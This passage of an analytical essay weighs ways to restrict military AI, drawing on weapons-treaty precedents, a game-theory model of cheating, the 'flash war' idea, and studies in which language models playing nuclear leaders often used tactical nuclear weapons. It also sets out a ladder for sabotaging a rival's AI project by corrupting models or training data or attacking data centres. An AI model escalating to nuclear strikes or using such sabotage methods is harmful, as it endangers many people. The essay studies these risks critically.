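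The method also checks only past conduct, so an army with years of perfect records could still change its software just before a coup. A country worried about this could require its army to also send the codes to a court or parliamentary committee, and bar weapons from firing without a receipt. This would make the check preventive, but the weapons would then depend on a communication link that an enemy could jam.

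### What earlier weapons treaties suggest

Governments have had to separate civilian from military uses of a technology before. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 lets states keep germs and toxins for peaceful purposes, and it has no inspectors. Soon after signing it, the Soviet leadership set up Biopreparat, an organisation that claimed to make vaccines and medicines but also developed weapons, and that eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after one of its directors, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989.

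The Soviet biological weapons programme is a bad precedent for a treaty on military software. It needed laboratories, fermenters and test sites, yet it stayed largely hidden behind a civilian organisation for about 15 years. A team that adapts a commercial model for an army needs far less equipment, but it still needs people, who can defect or talk to journalists.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, sends inspectors to civilian factories. It bans toxic chemicals according to their purpose, so a company may make plastics with a substance that an army may not put in a shell. By 2023, its members had destroyed all their declared stocks, more than 72,000 tonnes. Syria joined in 2013 but went on using chemical weapons, and investigators later blamed its air force for several attacks. A treaty on military AI could likewise allow a model for some purposes and ban it for others,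 but it would be harder to inspect for violations. A chemical inspector can test a sample and compare a factory's deliveries with its output, but a copy of a model gives little evidence of what its owner intends to do with it.

The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty allows most of its members reactors but not bombs, and inspectors keep accounts of their nuclear material. They treat eight kilograms of plutonium as enough for a first weapon, so they look for missing amounts of about that size. Civilian help can still lead to a bomb. India, which never joined the treaty, carried out its first nuclear test in 1974 with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Iraq did join, but hid a weapons programme until its defeat in 1991, after which inspectors obtained wider powers. Inspectors have a great advantage in tracking nuclear material because nobody can copy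 it. They would have the same advantage in tracking AI chips, but not AI models.

The two agreements with inspectors have worked better than the one without, though inspection may not be the only reason. Many armies had already decided that poison gas was of limited use to them. They find AI useful every day, often for tasks that nobody considers shameful, so a broad ban would require them to give up more. The precedents support limits on armed robots, which can be counted as they leave the factory, more than limits on the software an army runs on its office computers.

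### Secrecy and controls on civilian research

*Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation* warns that concern about military AI could hold back civilian research. The researchers, led by the Harvard neuroscientist Riley Simmons-Edler, argue that the gap between civilian and military AI is unusually small, so every civilian advance looks like a matter of national security. Governments that are unsure how much an advance matters may restrict it just in case. The researchers fear publication bans, limits on scientists' travel and military secrecy rules in university laboratories. Export controls on AI hardware already exist, and the researchers expect controls on software and algorithms to follow.

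The researchers also warn that, under the first additional protocol to the Geneva Conventions, a civilian object can become a lawful target if it makes an effective contribution to military action. It is unclear how this applies to a data centre that serves both a hospital and an army, or to a public model that soldiers have adapted. The researchers want states to define when such data centres and models become military objectives, because people who work on civilian AI may not know that an army depends on their work.

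This fear is not clearly a reason for or against restriction. If armies used less commercial AI, governments would have less reason to treat civilian laboratories as military assets. But a treaty that sent inspectors into those laboratories would impose some of the same controls. Apart from the hardware controls, much of the predicted damage has not happened.

The paper proposes that universities and companies separate their own civilian and military work. They would disclose military funding, use separate staff, models and computers for each, and let students join secret projects only if they explicitly choose to. This could protect academic freedom and give individual researchers a way to refuse military work, but it would not stop an army from using a published model.

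### Limits that could survive dual use

Simmons-Edler and his colleagues would also ban "AI generals", meaning systems that give battlefield orders to human soldiers. A ban on research could not keep this capability from armies, because any commercial model that writes fluent instructions has a crude version of it. A ban on using AI generals might still work, since an army could hardly use them without many soldiers finding out. Secret surveillance of officers is much harder to detect, because a few technicians could run it.

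A robot army is slow to build and hard to hide, which would help governments enforce limits on armed robots. As civilian robots improve, governments would have to extend those limits to kits that turn civilian machines into weapons, and perhaps to factories that could be converted to military production, which Forethought wants governments to oversee. This would cost civilian industry something, but far less than halting the development of general-purpose models.

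A legislature can restrict military uses that depend only on software in ways that no supplier can. Hegseth's January memorandum requires every new AI contract to allow "any lawful use", so what the military may do under those contracts depends on what Congress has forbidden. A statute against autonomous attacks on people inside the United States would narrow all those contracts at once. It would also bind the Pentagon when it used a model with public weights, which no company can withhold.

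## Would restriction make war more or less likely?

A statute of that kind would bind only one country's forces. Many supporters of military AI therefore fear that holding back would tempt a faster enemy to attack. Advocates of restriction worry more that automated forces could start a war nobody wanted or escalate a small clash. A government that cannot persuade a rival to hold back might also sabotage the rival's programme, which the rival may treat as an act of war.

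### Facing a faster enemy

On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Scharre repeated a question from Robert Work, the former US deputy defense secretary: if America's competitors "go to Terminators", and the machines' decisions are "bad, but they're faster", how should America respond? The question is hard for advocates of restriction because even if people make better decisions than machines, the faster side may still win. Like Gubrud, Scharre expects rivals to push each other into faster automation. He finds the idea of a speed limit on war appealing but doesn't know how anyone would enforce it.

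Whether giving up a weapon invites attack seems to depend on what other weapons a state has left. In 1994 Ukraine agreed to give up the nuclear warheads it had inherited from the Soviet Union, and Russia seized Crimea twenty years later. Moscow had kept control of the launch codes, so the warheads might not have protected Ukraine, but any government that thinks of disarming still worries about the case. The United States gave up biological weapons on its own in 1969, and nobody attacked it for that reason, because it still had an enormous nuclear arsenal.

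A state can also be well behind a rival and still deter it. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) points out that China deters the United States with about 600 nuclear warheads against America's 3,700. A nuclear power that kept people in charge of its drones might lose some battles, but it would hardly become an easy victim. The risk would be greater if AI threatened the nuclear forces themselves. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) suggests that AI might locate missile submarines and mobile launchers, which survive today because an enemy cannot find them. A country with no nuclear weapons and a hostile neighbour has much less room to restrict its military use of AI.

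### What a cheat stands to gain

If rivals held back together, neither would fall behind, but each would have to trust the other not to cheat. That trust depends partly on how likely a cheat is to be caught. In a made-up example, two states each get 3 points if both refrain from some kind of military AI, and 1 if both adopt it. A state that cheats without getting caught gets 4. If the other state catches it, the agreement collapses, both adopt the technology, and the cheat gets 1.

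If the chance of detection is *p*, cheating is worth 4(1 − *p*) + 1*p* = 4 − 3*p* on average, while honesty is worth 3. Cheating is therefore no better than honesty if *p* is at least 1/3. If undetected cheating were worth 10 instead, perhaps because the weapon could win a war outright, cheating would be worth 10 − 9*p* on average, and *p* would have to be at least 7/9. Inspectors would then have to catch almost four in five cheats rather than one in three.

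Governments act on how large they believe the prize is, and they may overestimate it. AI Frontiers reports that policymakers tend to see AI as a winner-takes-all technology. In the 1950s many Americans wrongly believed that the Soviet Union was ahead in bombers and then in missiles, and these beliefs fed the arms race.

Deterrence also depends on how long the cheating takes. If inspectors have a 20 percent chance each year of detecting a secret programme, they have a 36 percent chance over two years (1 − 0.8^2), which is enough to deter cheating for the smaller prize. They need seven years to deter cheating for the larger one. A secret robot army might well take that long to build, but new software for existing drones might take a weekend, and inspectors can learn little from software even when they see it.

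The example so far covers only the temptation to cheat, but a state must also fear being cheated. Suppose *p* is 1/3, the victim of undetected cheating gets 0, and a state that leaves the agreement openly gets 1. An honest state then does better to stay than to leave unless it thinks the chance that its rival is cheating is above 75 percent. If the cheat could conquer its victim, leaving the victim with −10, that threshold falls to about 21 percent. Two governments that both meant to keep their word could then abandon the agreement out of suspicion.

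Negotiators can make cheating less attractive by letting each side keep its defences. A secret swarm of drones is less effective against a country that still has automatic guns and well-protected networks. This is another reason to ban machines that attack people rather than all military AI.

### Flash war

On 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of American shares lost about 600 points in five minutes and regained most of them within the next twenty. According to the regulators' report, an investment fund had set a program to sell $4.1 billion of futures contracts at a pace that depended on trading volume, regardless of price. High-speed trading programs bought the contracts and passed them rapidly back and forth. This raised trading volume, so the fund's program sold faster. Then the exchange's safety system paused trading in the contracts for five seconds, and their price began to recover.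 Prosecutors later also blamed a trader in London who had placed large orders that he meant to cancel.

Scharre worries about a "flash war", in which opposing weapons react to each other too quickly for people to intervene. For example, one army's drones might swerve to avoid a radar, and the other army's defences might classify this as an attack and fire. The drones would fire back, and by the time an officer understood what was happening, both sides would have losses to avenge, even though every machine could have followed its instructions. Stock exchanges halt trading when prices move too violently, but Scharre sees no good way to pause a war.

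Armies also keep their software secret, so neither side can test how its machines would behave against the other's. *The Cautious Path to Strategic Advantage*, a white paper for EFF (Eckersley, 2018), calls these interactions impossible to model and the greatest risk of military AI. According to AI Frontiers, rival systems will probably first meet in a real crisis.

The comparison with the stock market has limits. Missiles take time to arrive, and drones run out of fuel and ammunition, so a flash war would contain pauses that a market does not. Those pauses would help only if people used them well, and the *Vincennes* disaster shows that people can also misjudge an attack when they have only minutes. An enemy will also try to deceive an army's machines far more persistently than one trader in London deceived the market.

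### Why Petrov doubted the alarm

Scharre uses the false alarm Petrov faced in 1983 to explain what a person can add. Petrov relied on things the Soviet warning system did not take into account. He knew the satellites were new, and he distrusted new equipment. He also thought a real American attack would involve far more than the five missiles the system reported. When he called the ground radar stations, they had detected nothing. Petrov later said he had still thought the alarm was about as likely to be real as false. Scharre argues that an automated system would have done whatever its programmers told it to do, without understanding what was at stake.

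Luisa Rodriguez, who was interviewing him, objected that modern language models can draw on a great deal of context and might reason about why anyone would launch only five missiles. She has a point, since a current model could probably list all of Petrov's reasons. It is much less certain that the model would weigh them correctly in a real emergency, which no developer can rehearse. But Petrov's decision is a single case, and another officer might have passed the warning on.

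Scharre would allow some AI in nuclear warning systems, because better detection could give leaders more time and more reliable information. He is more worried about leaving judgement to machines in a crisis, when commanders often have to give vague orders. A government can tell an officer to defend himself but not to start a war, and the officer will do his best to work out what that means. Scharre is not sure that an AI would understand the consequences the same way.

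### Doubts about machine-speed war

Some scholars doubt that armies will ever fight at machine speed on a large scale. According to *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, an essay in the Texas National Security Review, commercial AI works well because companies have plenty of data, many chances to practise and stable laws, and war offers little of this. The essay cites David Parnas, a computer scientist who resigned from an advisory panel on President Reagan's missile defence programme. He argued that nobody could test the programme's software under realistic conditions before the war it was meant for. Programmers usually repair military software in the field, but this war would last only 30 to 90 minutes. The essay expects military AI to bring unmanageable complexity and long, limited conflicts rather than the promised quick victories.

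This is a good reason to doubt predictions of fully automated battles, but the American drive for speed in 2026 suggests that armies may field software they cannot test properly. The war between the United States and Iran that year also had features of both pictures. People, not machines, decided to start it, and it went on for months. But AI Frontiers cites a military analysis that called the hunt for Iranian missiles and drones a "90-second war" because each side found and attacked targets so quickly.

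### When fewer soldiers die

AI weapons could also make war more likely because attacking would do a government less political damage. Simmons-Edler and colleagues expect this even if they assume that the weapons follow basic military ethics and kill no more civilians than human armies do. More capable weapons would make the problem worse, because governments would have to risk fewer soldiers.

The researchers expect more low-intensity clashes between major powers, and any of these clashes could grow into a larger war. A weaker country can no longer deter an invader by killing its soldiers, so it may turn to terrorism or assassination to make the invader's public feel the war's effects. The researchers also expect journalists and legislators to find out less about wars where few people are present.

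The argument that military AI makes war more likely rests mainly on incentives, and some evidence points the other way. In June 2019 Iran shot down an American surveillance drone. President Trump prepared strikes in retaliation but called them off because, he said, killing an estimated 150 people would not be proportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. He would have found it much harder to hold back if a pilot had died. Machines might therefore make clashes more common but each clash less likely to become a war. Nobody knows the real figures, but if there were three times as many clashes and each was half as likely to become a war, the overall risk would still rise by about half.

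Simmons-Edler and colleagues recommend that states keep a significant number of people on the battlefield, publish what autonomous weapons they deploy, and place independent observers in command centres. The first recommendation resembles the proposal to keep AI out of armies, but its reasoning is harsher. Soldiers would make war less likely because they can die, even if they never refuse an order, and a government would find it hard to explain that to their families.

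### Language models in a nuclear crisis

Software could also contribute to a war by giving leaders bad advice. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. They played 21 games, totaling 329 turns, against one another and against copies of themselves. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move and announced an intended action. It then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war, and both sides moved at the same time. Occasionally an accident made a nuclear-level action up to three steps more extreme, and only the side that had the accident was told it was accidental.

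In 95 percent of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield. Models reached all-out nuclear war three times, once because Gemini chose it and twice because an accident escalated a lesser choice by GPT-5.2. No model picked any of the eight options for making concessions. Nuclear threats and strikes led the opponent to de-escalate only a quarter of the time. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one.

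No people played Payne's games, so the study cannot support the New York Post's report that AI models were more willing than people to start a nuclear war. The rules also encouraged escalation, because the side that took the more extreme action generally gained territory, and a side with enough territory won. Payne's instructions to the models described one of the two leaders as unpredictable and highly tolerant of risk. Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few to establish all of his findings firmly, and he could not fully separate the effect of a deadline from the rest of the scenario. He also expected newer models to replace the three he tested soon.

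A larger study found much less nuclear use. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight models multiple-choice questions about what a state should do, five times each. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, every model chose to use nuclear weapons in fewer than 2 percent of its answers. Threats to use them were more common, at 8 to 22 percent depending on the model. GPT-5.2 took part in both studies, so the difference is probably due in large part to how the tests were designed. In the smaller study, the model was trying to win a continuing contest, while in the larger one it gave advice once and never saw the result.

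The models' answers were also inconsistent. A model gave the same answer all five times for only 43 percent of the escalation questions, and for 24 percent it chose a nuclear option in some runs but not in others. On average, models recommended a nuclear threat or strike in 31 percent of answers when advising North Korea and in 10 percent when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues point out that some of that gap may reflect real differences in strategy. The inconsistency between runs is harder to excuse, because a president can learn to allow for advice that is always too aggressive but not for advice that changes each time he asks.

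These experiments follow earlier work, including a 2024 study by Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues in which most of the models escalated and a few used nuclear weapons. Those models are now obsolete, so the study is mainly of historical interest.

### Will people keep the nuclear decision?

AI Frontiers argues that none of this will lead to a machine starting a nuclear war, because leaders will not give up the most important decision of their lives. American law calls for a human in the loop for nuclear decisions, and Biden and Xi agreed on the same principle in 2024. Authoritarian rulers are even less likely to share the power to launch. In China, only the chairman of the Central Military Commission has that power, and a study of more than 9,000 Chinese military requests for AI projects found none about nuclear decisions. There is also no data from a nuclear war to train a system to make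 these decisions. According to Jensen and colleagues, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all but Israel and North Korea, have said in some form that people will stay in control.

The argument is convincing about the order to launch, but less convincing about the information behind it, because a leader who keeps the decision can still base it on a machine's mistake. Petrov had no authority to launch anything, but it mattered whether he believed a report. AI Frontiers says leaders are very unlikely to ask an AI for advice about a nuclear strike, but notes that American and Pakistani leaders have already reacted to AI-generated images and spread them.

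An AI Frontiers essay warns that AI could lead people into a nuclear war. Arms races make states feel less secure, and leaders may misjudge what their own AI or an enemy's can do. New hypersonic weapons, which use AI to steer around defences, could also cut the time leaders have to decide from about 15–30 minutes to less than ten. The essay therefore argues that regulating such weapons should take priority over concerns about AI that launches missiles.

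### Sabotage as deterrence

A government that cannot get an agreement might use force. *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, introduced Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, the scheme of deterrence by sabotage that Fujimoto and Benz describe. The paper is mainly about superintelligence, AI that is far better than people at almost every intellectual task. A state that built one could dominate its rivals if it kept control, or endanger everyone if it lost control. Either prospect would give rivals a strong reason to stop the project, and a state that knew this might not start it.

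The threats form a ladder:

1. Spies find out what a rival's developers are doing.
2. Insiders or hackers secretly corrupt the model or its training data, or make the chips fail more often.
3. Open cyberattacks disable the cooling of a data centre or a power plant that supplies it.
4. Missiles or bombs destroy the data centres or power plants.
5. The conflict spreads to other targets.

Hendrycks and colleagues think cyberattacks would usually be enough. They also think a state could not protect its project by burying it, because an underground data centre takes three to five times as long to build and rivals could sabotage the construction. In their view, this kind of deterrence already exists, and governments only need to recognise it and keep it stable.

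But the comparison with nuclear deterrence is weak, because a nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, whereas this scheme requires a state to strike first, at a project that has not yet harmed anyone. The state could attack a rival that was only training an ordinary commercial model, or wait so long that the rival may already have what it wanted. *Superintelligence Strategy* tries to address this by having rivals explain the escalation ladder to each other in advance and open their data centres to inspection. However, Hendrycks and colleagues reject a voluntary halt to AI development partly because nobody can verify it, and their own scheme also needs reliable inspection, or at least very good spying. They expect the threat of attack to persuade states to let inspectors in, but states could respond by hiding their work instead.

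Another difficulty is that sabotage can go unnoticed. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that training runs are unpredictable, so a saboteur can pass off the damage as an ordinary fault. A government that never learns of an attack has no reason to be deterred by it. If it expects sabotage, it may also blame a rival for an ordinary fault and retaliate. The paper recommends making every side's willingness to attack common knowledge, which helps with deterrence but could make such false accusations more likely.

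Attacks on data centres would also harm people outside the conflict. The paper proposes building the centres far from cities, which would protect city residents but not a hospital that relies on the computers. Inspections are supposed to help states spare centres that only serve consumers, but this will be difficult where the same building also trains new models.

Past sabotage has not always led to war. The Stuxnet computer worm, which *Superintelligence Strategy* gives as a model, damaged Iranian centrifuges without starting a war. Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981, and Iraq did not strike back, but it then built a larger programme in secret. Neither Iran nor Iraq had nuclear weapons to retaliate with, as China and the United States do. Sabotage also usually only delays a programme, so a state may have to repeat it. If each attack had a 5 percent chance of starting a war, ten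 attacks would have about a 40 percent chance of starting at least one (1 − 0.95^10).

The scheme from Hendrycks and colleagues does not support the proposal to keep AI out of the military. They consider AI weapons increasingly essential to military strength and want to bring AI carefully into command. Their plan is close to the reverse of the proposal, because they would threaten a rival's most advanced civilian laboratories while automating their own country's forces.

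### Agreed, unilateral and forcible restriction

An agreement can reduce the danger of accidents on both sides, and its main risk is undetected cheating. That risk is smallest for weapons that take years to build and that leave a country's defences intact. Rivals can also agree on how their machines should behave without giving any of them up. Eckersley recommended that armed forces hold talks and reach written understandings to prevent accidental escalation. In 1972 the American and Soviet navies agreed on rules to stop their ships and aircraft from manoeuvring dangerously near each other. Similar rules could keep drone swarms a set distance apart, or require them to withdraw after a first exchange of fire. Each side could see whether the other was following such rules, which it cannot do with a promise about software.

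A state that restricts its military AI when others don't accepts some military weakness, and how much depends on what it gives up. A navy without automatic missile defences could lose ships within minutes. But a country that requires an officer with independent information to confirm every nuclear warning gives up very little and becomes less likely to start a war by mistake. Eckersley thought even unilateral restraint could serve the interests of a major power. Unilateral restraint can also interrupt a flash war, which needs fast machines on both sides. If one side waits for a person to decide, the cycle of reactions stops, although that side may lose some equipment while it waits.

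Restricting a rival's AI by force brings the danger of war forward. A government that bombs a data centre accepts that danger to avoid a worse position later, based on an estimate of its rival's progress that may be wrong. The attack also worsens the crisis while leaving the government's own automated forces as prone to accidents as before. The other two kinds of restriction don't require force. A state can keep people in its own nuclear warning system this year, while it negotiates over drones, without threatening to attack another country's laboratories.
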